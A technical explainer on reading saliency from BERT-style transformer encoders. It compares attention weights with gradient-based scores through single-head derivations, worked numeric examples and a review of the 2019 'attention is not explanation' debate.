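# Attention weights and gradients as saliency in transformer encoders: what each measures, and what null-space projection and value-norm weighting correct

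## How an encoder layer computes, and how saliency scores are read from it

A transformer encoder is a neural network that reads a whole text at once and turns each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) into a vector of numbers that depends on the tokens around it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example, and researchers still fine-tune it and its relatives to classify film reviews, hate speech or slanted news sentences. A saliency score is a number assigned to each token that is meant to show how much the classifier's label depended on it. These scores can come from attention weights, which the network already computes on the way to its output, or from gradients, which require one extra pass backwards through the network. Gradients measure how fast the output would change if a token's vector moved slightly.

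Attention and gradients often pick out different tokens. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, computed seven scores for one text that contained the words "popular" and "questionable". All seven marked "questionable" as highly significant. Both attention scores, the average weight and the largest weight, ranked "popular" first, but none of the four gradient-based scores did. Their sentiment classifier has a single attention layer and is much smaller than BERT, but BERT shows a similar split. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, averaged each word's score over a test set of film-review sentences. The word with the highest average gradient score was "mess". When they traced attention weights back through the layers instead, "repetitive" ranked first and "in" ranked second.

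The next questions are what each of these numbers measures and whether correcting the attention weights can make them a better guide to what the output depends on. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain predictions at all, and much of that argument depends on the arithmetic of a single layer.

### The steps of one layer

BERT first gives each token an embedding, the sum of learned vectors for the token, its position and its text segment. We write x_i for the vector of token i as it enters a layer. This is the embedding in the first layer and the previous layer's output at that position in every later layer.

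Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel. A head multiplies every incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value (the network also adds a bias vector each time):

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

To decide how much token i takes from token j, the head computes the dot product of i's query and j's key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. It divides by √d_h, where d_h is the length of the query vector, and puts the results for all tokens through a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one:

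α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d_h) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d_h)

α_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j. The exponential makes it positive for every unmasked token j. The weights from token i sum to one, so one weight can increase only if another decreases.

The head then uses the weights to average the value vectors:

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Queries and keys affect the head's output only through α. The content that moves from one position to another is all in v.

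Next comes the output projection. The layer lays the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by a matrix W_O. Cutting W_O into slices, one per head, gives the same result as a plain sum, and both Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, and Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, build on this rearrangement:

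z_i = Σ_h Σ_j α^h_ij f^h(x_j), with f^h(x_j) = W_O^h v^h_j

Here h runs over the heads, and f(x_j) is the transformed value: the value vector after the head's slice of the output projection, in the form in which the layer adds it to its output. (A constant bias drops out of the sum, since it belongs to no token.)

Two more steps finish the layer:

a_i = LN(x_i + z_i)
x_i(new) = LN(a_i + FFN(a_i))

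The x_i inside the first bracket is the residual connection. It adds the token's old vector unchanged, so the token contributes to its own new representation in a way that α_ii does not measure. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales and shifts each component by learned constants. FFN is the feed-forward block, which consists of two learned linear maps with a non-linear function between them. It has its own residual connection.

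The attention sum is the only one of these steps that moves information between positions. The residual connection, the normalisations and the feed-forward block work on each position separately, but they can change how much that information contributes to the new vector. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) therefore treats the attention weights as only one part of context mixing, which is how much a token's new representation draws on the other tokens in a layer.

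BERT-base stacks 12 of these layers, each with 12 heads. Its token vectors have 768 components, so each head works with queries, keys and values of 768/12 = 64 components. For a 20-token sentence, each head computes a 20-by-20 grid of attention weights, which makes 57,600 weights across the network's 144 heads. Saliency assigns one score to each token, so using attention as saliency requires choosing how to reduce these weights to 20 scores.

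BERT puts a [CLS] marker before the text and a [SEP] marker at the end of each segment. A fine-tuned classifier's decision depends on the last layer's vector at the [CLS] position, so the weights *from* [CLS] look like the relevant ones to read. [SEP] only marks a boundary, yet it receives a lot of weight. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) averaged the attention of BERT-base's heads over 1,000 Wikipedia segments. Early heads attended heavily to [CLS], middle heads to [SEP], and deep heads to full stops and commas, and often more than half of a head's attention went to such tokens. Fine-tuning does not seem to change this. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) looked for fine-tuned heads in which every token attends to the same linguistically meaningful word. Some heads gave more weight to nouns or negations than before fine-tuning, but those weights were negligible compared with the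 ones on [CLS] and [SEP].

### Scores from attention

The plainest score takes the last layer, reads off the weight from [CLS] to each token, and averages over heads. With c for the position of [CLS] and H for the number of heads:

s_j = (1/H) Σ_h α^h_cj

Raw attention is the uncorrected attention weight. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses last-layer [CLS] attention on BERT and on RoBERTa, a closely related model that was pretrained differently. The paper notes that this measure does not account for how earlier layers routed the information, and that raw attention is often highest on function words and delimiters.

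Averaging over heads can hide a token that one head weights heavily. Suppose one head of twelve gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven give it 0.02. Its average is about 0.09, which ranks it below a token that gets 0.15 from every head. Taking the maximum instead of the mean reverses the order. *Learning to Explain* (2026) avoids this choice by keeping BERT's twelve last-layer heads separate. It also uses the weights in the other direction, from each token to [CLS], and trains a small network to identify which of these patterns indicate importance.

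Attention weights have no sign, however they are aggregated, so they can't show whether a token counts for or against a prediction. *Beyond Attention* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that diagnoses inflammatory bowel disease from gut bacteria, with bacterial species in place of words. According to a signed gradient method, the two species with the most [CLS] attention were among the strongest evidence for *health*.

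### Scores from gradients

Let y be the model's output for the class of interest, usually the raw class score before it becomes a probability. The gradient with respect to the token's input embedding, g_i = ∂y/∂x_i, is a vector whose entries are the rates at which y changes as each component of the embedding changes. Gradient saliency is any token score computed from g_i, and several such scores are in use.

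The gradient norm is the length ‖g_i‖. It is never negative, so it cannot separate tokens that raise y from tokens that lower it.

Gradient×input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, component by component. Summing the products gives a signed score, g_i·x_i, the version Lopardo and colleagues use. Modarressi and colleagues instead take the length of the vector of products, ‖g_i ⊙ x_i‖, where ⊙ is the component-by-component product. The two scores can differ greatly. If a token's only non-zero products are +2 and −2, the signed score is 0 and the length is about 2.8. Papers call both "gradient×input", so it is worth checking which one a reported result uses.

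Both versions use the slope at a single point, and a slope can mislead where the function has flattened out. Take an output that rises in step with x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient×input, even though setting x to zero would wipe out the whole output. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call this saturation and describe integrated gradients as the method that deals with it. Integrated gradients needs a baseline input b, such as all-zero vectors. It moves from the baseline to the real input in m equal steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

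IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k g_i(b + (k/m)(x − b)), with k from 1 to m

In the example, with a baseline of zero and many small steps, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the full output. Ferrando and colleagues run the method on BERT with 100 steps and a baseline of repeated [MASK] vectors (the placeholder BERT learned to fill in during pretraining), leaving [CLS] and [SEP] in place.

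The formula also gives exactly zero to any token that equals its baseline. In the bacteria model, species absent from a sample still receive some attention because softmax gives every unmasked token a positive weight. However, *Beyond Attention* reports that their integrated gradients are exactly zero.

Chen and colleagues also test a hybrid that multiplies each last-layer attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. This derivative differs from g_i, which is taken with respect to the embedding.

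### Removing a token, and comparing two rankings

The blank-out score is computed without derivatives. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, replace each token in turn with an "unknown word" token and record how much the predicted probability of the correct class changes. This takes n + 1 runs of the model for n tokens. Others set the embedding to zero or leave the word out. All of these edits produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova warn that the probability may drop for that reason alone, even if the missing token was unimportant.

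Because the scores have different units, most studies compare them using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two rankings match. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated rankings.

Abnar and Zuidema fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for sentiment analysis and compared its last-layer attention with input gradients on 100 test sentences. The average rank correlation was 0.09. Gradient-based scores and other attribution scores do not always agree with each other either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5.

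Saliency scores can be judged on plausibility, which is how well they match what a person would highlight, or on faithfulness, which is how well they reflect what the model's output depends on. Chen and colleagues tested plausibility on news sentences in which experts had highlighted the biased words, measuring how well each score ranked those words above the rest. Last-layer [CLS] attention in a standard fine-tuned BERT-base did poorly, reaching 0.523 where 0.5 is chance. This result doesn't measure faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on the wrong words would be implausible.

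### Mixing, sensitivity and contribution

Some of the disagreement between scores may not be a disagreement at all, because the scores are not all measurements of the same thing.

An attention weight measures exactly what share of token j's value vector goes into one head's output at position i. But it describes only that step. By the upper layers, the vector at position j already contains information from other tokens, as Bastings and Filippova point out. The weight also leaves out everything that happens afterwards. In an extreme case that Lopardo and colleagues describe for their one-layer model, the final linear layer maps a token's value vector to zero, so that value adds nothing to the prediction, whatever the token's attention weight.

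The gradient norm measures sensitivity, or how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a token's embedding x_j. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) likewise interprets the derivative as the response of a class score to small changes in a representation. The gradient norm covers the whole path from embedding to output, including how a change in x_j shifts the attention weights, but it does not measure the size of x_j itself.

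A token's contribution is how much of the output it supplies. Suppose y = 3a + 0.5b, with a = 0.1 and b = 4. The output is six times as sensitive to a as to b, but a adds only 0.3 to it, while b adds 2. Bastings and Filippova also distinguish sensitivity from contribution, though they reserve the word "saliency" for contribution. They class gradient×input and integrated gradients as measures of contribution. The blank-out score also measures contribution. In a linear model like this one, signed gradient×input equals the drop in y from setting the token to zero. In BERT the two can differ, because the output may not change linearly between the real embedding and the zero vector.

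A contribution is also always relative to a reference point, which Sarpong and Commey list among the choices that define an attribution method. Text has no obvious neutral reference. A zero vector, a [MASK] vector and an unknown-word token can each represent a word's absence, and the same word's contribution to the output can differ depending on which is used.

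## What the gradient of an attention head contains that its weights do not

The softmax and the weighted average in an attention head both have simple derivatives, so we can write out the gradient for a single head in full and see which parts of it are already in the attention weights.

### From weights to scores

Take one head at the [CLS] position, and suppose that the class score y is a linear function of the head's output o. The vector w that turns o into y is the readout. From here on, g_j is a single number, the readout applied to token j's value vector:

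g_j = w·v_j
y = w·o = Σ_j α_j g_j

So y is a weighted average of the g's, and α_j g_j is token j's signed contribution to it. Only this interpretation of α_j g_j requires a linear readout. BERT isn't linear above the head, but the derivatives below still hold for the path through this head if w is the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses a gradient of this kind, but takes it from a training loss instead of a class score.

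The derivative with respect to an attention weight is immediate:

∂y/∂α_j = g_j

For a single linear head, the derivative g_j with respect to the attention weight α_j does not depend on α_j, so a token with a weight of 0.001 can have the largest weight gradient in the text. Multiplying the derivative by the weight gives α_j g_j, the hybrid score that Chen and colleagues tested. In this linear case, the score is the token's signed contribution.

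A head cannot change one weight alone, however, because its weights sum to one. It can only change the scores that go into the softmax. Let s_j = q·k_j/√d_h be token j's score, where q is the [CLS] query. Raising s_j raises α_j at the rate α_j(1 − α_j) and lowers every other weight α_k at the rate α_j α_k. The chain rule then gives

∂y/∂s_j = α_j(1 − α_j) g_j − Σ_{k≠j} α_j α_k g_k = α_j(g_j − y)

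The score gradient for token j, α_j(g_j − y), compares g_j with y, the attention-weighted average of g over all tokens. More attention to token j raises the output if g_j is above y and lowers it if g_j is below y, even when g_j is positive. The score gradients sum to zero over all tokens, since Σ α_j g_j − y Σ α_j = y − y = 0.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the same formula that gradient descent raises the scores of tokens whose values reduce the loss more than average, and also moves those values further in the direction that reduces the loss. This gives some reason to expect attention weights in a trained model to be higher on useful tokens. But the gradient on a score shrinks once the loss is near zero or the attended values are about equally useful, and the paper's simulations use small synthetic tasks.

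### Three tokens worked through

Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their value vectors are (0.1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the readout is w = (1, −1). The dot products of the value vectors with w are g = 0.1, 2 and −3, and their weighted sum is y = 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.17.

| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Order by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, α_j | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 |
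| Weight gradient, g_j | 0.1 | 2 | −3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Signed contribution, α_j g_j | 0.07 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Score gradient, α_j(g_j − y) | −0.049 | 0.366 | −0.317 | 2, 3, 1 |

Token 1 receives 70% of the attention but contributes least because its value vector is short. Ranking the tokens by the gradient with respect to the attention weights reverses their attention ranking, giving a rank correlation of −1. The correlation between the attention weights and the absolute contributions is −0.5. This can happen in an ordinary, well-trained head when its value vectors differ in length and direction.

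The contribution and the score gradient rank the tokens in the same order, but for token 1 the contribution is positive and the score gradient is negative. The contribution is positive because token 1's value is slightly in favour of the class. The score gradient is negative because 0.1 is less than the average of 0.17, so moving attention from token 1 to the other tokens in proportion to their weights would raise y.

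Each number also matches a particular way of removing a token. If we set token 1's value vector to zero and leave the weights alone, y falls by 0.07, the contribution. If we mask token 1 out of the softmax instead, the other two weights grow to 2/3 and 1/3 and y *rises* to 0.33. In general, masking token j lowers y by

α_j(g_j − y) / (1 − α_j)

When the other tokens inherit a removed token's attention, the result of the removal test is the score gradient divided by the share of attention those tokens held before the removal. For token 1, this is −0.049/0.3, or about −0.163. A removal test can therefore give the same token opposite signs depending on whether the other tokens inherit its attention.

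### The attention matrix in the backward pass

In a full layer every position issues its own query, so there is one score gradient for every pair of tokens. These numbers form a grid of the same shape as the attention weights. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, derived this grid for GPT models, which are decoders: each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For query position i and token j the entry is

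R_ij = α_ij(g_ij − y_i) / √d_h

where g_ij applies the loss gradient at position i to token j's value, and y_i is the attention-weighted average of the g_ij. The backward pass computes R on the way to the query and key gradients. It multiplies R by the keys to get the query gradients, and the transpose of R by the queries to get the key gradients. Katz and Wolf call R "Reversed Attention" because it mixes queries and keys much as ordinary attention mixes values. Unlike ordinary attention it has signs, and each of its rows sums to zero.

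In the first example, GPT2-xl completed the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of" with "Florence". The backward pass used "Florence" as the target, and the head chosen for inspection had the largest R out of 1,200. Most entries in its R were near zero, and the few large ones pushed towards more attention on "Italy" and less on "France". In the second example, the prompt was "Cherry tomato is a type of" and the target was "tomato". The forward weights of a GPT2-small head were highest on the line break at the start, while R highlighted the link from "of" to "tomato".

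To test whether a large R marks an important head, they switched off all the heads in a model, restored them in ranked order, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They compared ranking by R with ranking by forward attention, a random order, and causal mediation, which alters each head's output in turn and measures the effect. On all six tasks they report for GPT2-xl with five solved examples in the prompt, R had the largest area and forward attention had a smaller area than the random order. On naming a country's capital, for instance, the areas were 0.42 for R, 0.40 for causal mediation, 0.19 for the random order, and 0.07 for forward attention. With only one solved example, causal mediation had a larger area than R on four of the six tasks.

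The poor result for forward attention is weaker evidence against it than it appears. Katz and Wolf ranked heads by the norm of the attention map. Since the weights from every position sum to one, that norm mainly measures how concentrated the weights are, and there is little reason to expect the heads with concentrated weights to be the important ones. The test also ranks only heads, so it doesn't show whether R ranks *tokens* well.

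Katz and Wolf also added averaged R maps to the forward attention weights without changing any parameters. On a task of naming antonyms with one solved example, this raised GPT2-xl's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.56. Adding averaged forward attention maps instead raised it to 0.43. The R maps came from training examples with known answers, so this is evidence that score gradients point towards attention patterns that would help with the task. It does not show which tokens the unedited model relied on. Katz and Wolf describe their tests as a proof of concept on simple tasks.

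### The gradient at a token's vector

Gradient saliency goes one step further back, to the token's vector x_j. This vector affects the head through its value and through its key, so the gradient has a value path and a key path:

∂y/∂x_j = α_j W_Vᵀw + α_j(g_j − y) W_Kᵀq/√d_h

The superscript T marks a transposed matrix. The token that issues the query, here [CLS], has an additional query path:

W_Qᵀ Σ_k α_k(g_k − y) k_k / √d_h

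Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) derived these terms in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* while studying how fast the output of self-attention can change. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) credits them with the first closed form for a single head. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) writes the value, key and query terms separately, as this section does.

On the value path, w and W_V are the same for every token, so the length of this part of the gradient is α_j times a constant, ‖W_Vᵀw‖. If we ignore the other paths, the gradient norm ranks tokens the same way raw attention does. For a fixed attention weight, doubling the length of v_j doubles the token's contribution but doesn't change the value-path gradient. Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors adds a factor that is missing from both raw attention and this part of the gradient norm. Gradient×input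 also accounts for the size of v_j. If we leave out the bias vectors, the dot product of x_j with the value-path gradient is α_j w·W_V x_j, which is α_j g_j.

The key path also has a direction that all tokens share, W_Kᵀq/√d_h. The gradient of every token except [CLS] is therefore a combination of the same two vectors, and only α_j and g_j − y vary from token to token. For one head, any difference between ranking tokens by gradient norm and ranking them by attention weight comes entirely from g_j − y.

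The three tokens from above can be given keys as well. Let W_V be the identity matrix, so that each token's vector is its value vector, and let W_Kᵀq/√d_h = (−0.659, −0.671), which reproduces the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. None of the three is the query token. The results are:

| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Order by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the value path | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 1, 2, 3 |
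| Gradient norm, both paths | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Signed gradient×input | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.34 | 3, 2, 1 |

The key path makes tokens 2 and 3 look more important than their attention weights do, but in this example the effect is too small to change the ranking. The gradient norm still ranks token 1 first, although that token contributes least.

Gradient×input does worse in one respect, since it gets the signs of tokens 2 and 3 wrong. Token 2 contributes 0.40 to y, and setting its vector to zero would lower y from 0.17 to −0.15. But its gradient×input is negative, because lengthening the vector slightly makes the value larger and the score more negative, and the loss of attention outweighs the larger value. The same happens for token 3 with the signs reversed.

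The three gradient×input scores also sum to 0.33, while y is 0.17. The extra 0.16 is the covariance between s_j and g_j under the attention weights. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derive this term for the general case and find a second covariance term, which comes from the query path. Their relevance propagation method treats the attention weights as constants, which removes both covariance terms and leaves only the value path.

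The gradient through the query path can be large even when the attention weights are all equal. Kim and colleagues prove this with a token whose vector is zero. For example, suppose three tokens have the one-component vectors 0, 10 and −10, and each token's query, key and value equal its vector. The first token's query is 0, so its scores are all 0, its three attention weights are 1/3, and its output is 0. If we change its vector from 0 to 0.1, its output rises to about 5.8. At the original vectors, the derivative of this output is 67 with respect to the first token and 1/3 with respect to each of the other two.

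*How Smooth Is Attention?* points out that layer normalisation bounds the inputs to each transformer layer, so vectors in BERT can't grow without limit, but the query path still matters. In the first layer, the [CLS] vector is the same for every text, so no word can affect the head through the [CLS] query. From the second layer on, the [CLS] vector contains information from the words, so a change in any word can shift the query and with it the whole row of attention weights. A last-layer weight reflects that shift but doesn't show which word caused it.

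### When the key and query paths vanish

The key and query paths both contain the factor α_j(g_j − y). When the softmax saturates, meaning that one token takes nearly all the attention, this factor is close to zero for every token, because y almost equals g_j for the dominant token and α_j is almost zero for the others. *Echo* (2026) proves that the gradient with respect to the query vanishes in this case. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) traces a training problem to saturation, since a saturated head passes almost no gradient to its query and key matrices. *LASER* (2024) also connects small attention weights to weak gradients for non-dominant tokens.

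Suppose a head reads two tokens with g = 1 and g = −1, and the first token's score is higher by 10. The first token gets a weight of 0.99995, and the score gradient is about 0.00009. This gradient understates how much the keys matter, because an edit to the text that reversed the gap between the scores would lower y from almost 1 to almost −1.

*AtP* (2024) describes this as a source of false negatives for a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each component of a language model matters. Its fix is to recompute the softmax with the changed key or query, then multiply the actual change in each attention weight by the gradient on that weight. In the two-token case, the weights change by −0.9999 and +0.9999, and multiplying by g gives −2, the correct answer. This adds little computation because the gradient on a weight, g_j, does not pass through the softmax.

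Score gradients can also vanish when no token dominates. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 with one-component values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1 and both attended tokens have g_j = 1, so g_j − y is zero for both. Lowering one score moves attention to the other token, which supplies the same content, so the output would change only if both scores were lowered together. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they tested, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. They tested decoder language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, so the counts need not carry over to BERT.

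Their remedy flattens the softmax during the backward pass, so that tokens with different values enter the comparison. Of their three changes to the gradient, this one seems to matter least for scoring input tokens. On a fact-checking dataset with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they measured how far the prediction fell when they removed the top-ranked tokens. The full method scored 0.62. Leaving out the flattened softmax reduced the score to 0.60, while leaving out each of the other two changes reduced it to 0.49 and 0.34. This is probably because self-repair does not cancel the gradient through the values. In the example, both attended tokens still receive a gradient of half the readout through their values, even though their score gradients are zero.

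In a saturated head, agreement between attention weights and gradient norms is not evidence that the top-ranked token contributed anything. Only the gradient through the value path remains, and its norm is proportional to α_j, so both scores rank the tokens in the same order.

### The full formula in a trained classifier

Lopardo and colleagues prove the value and key terms for a complete, if small, sentiment classifier. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the gradient at token t as an average over K heads:

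∂y/∂x_t = (1/K) Σ_i [ α_t W_Vᵀw + α_t(g_t − y_i) W_Kᵀq/√d_h ]

Here i runs over the heads, y_i is the output of head i, and every quantity inside the bracket belongs to that head. The theorem treats the [CLS] query as constant, so it omits the path through the query. In a one-layer model, this omission affects only the score of [CLS] itself.

They note that the gradient is, to a first approximation, linear in the attention weights, which explains part of the correlation other researchers have measured between gradients and attention. They expect the average attention weight to correlate with the mean or summed absolute components of the gradient, but they don't expect this for the maximum weight or the Euclidean gradient norm. They warn that the relationship may fail in deeper models. Even in one layer, the gradient is only approximately linear in the weights, because y_i also depends on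 them.

Their other comment concerns the readout. When a token's value is close to the average, the key path disappears and only α_t W_Vᵀw remains. The weight α_t is positive, but the components of W_Vᵀw may be negative, and then the token's mean gradient is negative too. This difference from attention is limited because W_Vᵀw is the same for every token, so within one head its sign can't separate words that favour the class from words that count against it. Separating them requires g_t, which enters through the key path or through multiplication by the input.

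When there are several heads, each has its own readout and value matrix, so the gradient gives some heads more influence than others, and the vectors from two heads can cancel. Averaging the attention weights across heads counts every head equally.

Lopardo and colleagues also derive what LIME measures on the same model. LIME is an explanation method that makes many copies of a text, replaces random sets of words with an unknown-word token, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and the coefficient of each word is its score. For one head and a word that occurs once, their Theorem 5.1 gives approximately

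LIME score of word j ≈ (3/2)(α_j g_j − α_j^unk g_j^unk)

where α_j^unk is the weight the unknown-word token would get at that position if it filled the whole text, and g_j^unk is the readout of its value there. Up to a constant factor, LIME thus measures the word's signed contribution minus the contribution of its replacement. If the two are equal, the score is near zero however much attention the word receives. Lopardo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the replacement token with care.

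When we multiply the gradient by the input, the result shares the term α_j g_j with the LIME formula, but the LIME formula has no comparison with the average value. The theorem's assumptions may be part of the reason. It requires distinct words and a text much shorter than the model's input window, and it bounds the exponentiated scores above and below by constants. Under those conditions, no word can take a large share of the attention. The formula worked well on real reviews with repeated words, but the proof does not cover a head that puts most of its weight on one token, as many BERT heads do with [SEP].

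The one-layer classifier also lacks a residual connection and a feed-forward block. Lopardo and colleagues say a residual connection would be easy to add to the analysis, because it is linear. More layers would be harder, since approximation errors can build up from one layer to the next.

The paper offers a small experiment instead of a proof for deeper models. A classifier with six layers of six heads, trained on film reviews, reached 82% accuracy. For a single review, the correlation between LIME scores and average first-layer attention was −0.424, or 0.672 with absolute values. The paper attributes the minus sign to the review being negative, because words that matter get high attention weights and most of those words have negative LIME scores in a negative review. The experiment compares scores for only one review and includes no gradient scores, so it gives little evidence of how well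 the single-layer formula holds in a deep encoder.

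## The view that attention weights describe a single head and need not match gradients

Researchers began arguing in 2019 over whether attention weights explain predictions. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks, not transformers. The usual model was a BiLSTM, which processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. Each state can carry information from any other word in the text. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states using softmax weights, and a final layer predicts a label from the average.

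### The 2019 experiments

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two requirements for attention weights to explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

For the first requirement they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of tokens and subtracts the share of pairs that two scores order differently from the share they order the same way. A τ of 0.4 means that the scores agree on 70% of the pairs. One comparison score was the change in the prediction after leaving a word out. The other amounts to the absolute value of signed gradient×input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. Some of the average correlations with attention were:

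| Task and class | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging encoder in the last column replaces the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. With the attention weights held fixed, a word's gradient score in that model is roughly |α_j g_j|, the size of its signed contribution, so it shares the factor α_j with the attention weight. In the BiLSTM, the gradient for a word also includes its influence on the hidden states at every other position, each with its own attention weight. Jain and Wallace also suspected that the correlations were low because attention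 is computed over mixed hidden states but displayed over the original words. Holding the weights fixed removes the key path from the gradient, so the key path can't be the cause of the low correlations.

For the second requirement, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network's hidden states and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found weights with almost no overlap with the originals. The main exception was records that the model classified as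 diabetic, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the output.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether the weights rank the attention layer's own inputs by their effect on the decision. They ignored everything before that layer and called such a ranking the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might meet. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. Some combined words into sentence vectors before applying the final attention layer to those vectors. Serrano and Smith tested a weight by setting it to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one.

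Removing the input with the highest weight usually changed the output distribution more than removing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. The masking formula from the single-head derivation helps explain this. Removing input j lowers a class score by α_j(g_j − y)/(1 − α_j), which is small when that input supports the class about as much as the average input does. Serrano and Smith similarly suggest that several sentences in a document may each be enough to identify its topic.

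They also removed inputs one after another until the predicted class changed, and compared four orders of removal: random, by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to the weight (g_j in the single-head notation), and by the product of weight and gradient (α_j g_j). An order that needs fewer removals is better at finding what the decision depends on. Attention did better than random. But in every model with an encoder before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the class first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. The product order often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient order. Both the gradient and the product take account of what an input supplies.

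The results again depended on the type of encoder. Models in which each hidden state drew only on nearby words changed class after far fewer removals than recurrent ones. In models with no encoder, attention ranked the inputs about as well as the gradient or better, although the product was still often ahead. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) supports the same explanation by showing that attention weights matter more when a recurrent model is trained to keep each hidden state close to its own word. On film-review sentences, shuffling the weights lowered F1 (an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall) by 5 to 6.5 points in the ordinary models and by 18 to 20 in the modified ones.

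### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that normally compute them. Nobody had shown that a trained network could produce such weights across a whole dataset. It is also unsurprising that many different weightings give the same output when a binary classifier reduces 179 words to one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore describe attention as one possible explanation rather than the only one.

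They first checked whether attention improved performance on each task by forcing the weights to be equal. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics. They dropped both news datasets from the later tests, since learned weights can't explain much when a model performs nearly as well without them.

They then trained whole networks as adversaries to match the original model's predictions while moving attention away from its weights, using one set of parameters for all texts. On film reviews, the best adversary with clearly different weights scored an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. Its weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately, but the experiment confirmed that a trained network can predict equally well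 with a different attention pattern.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without any context. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original BiLSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The order was the same on one of the other three datasets. On diabetes records, the original weights again did best, but equal weights did worst. On anemia records, the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter for the label.

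This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they're faithful. A word can help predict a label even if the BiLSTM's output doesn't depend on how much attention the word receives. The adversary shows how this can happen, because it classified reviews accurately while attending to positions whose words were of little use on their own. Its hidden states at those positions must have carried information from elsewhere in the text.

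Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. If a plausible rationale is enough, a second rationale does not undermine the first, and people have to judge the quality of each. If the explanation must be faithful, they accept that their own adversaries are a reason for caution. In 2024, Lopardo and colleagues still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

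### What the recurrent models leave open

These results don't transfer directly to BERT. A BiLSTM mixes information across words through recurrence and then applies attention once, so its attention layer is a nearly optional last step. In BERT, attention does all the mixing between positions, in every layer. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head self-attention might behave differently.

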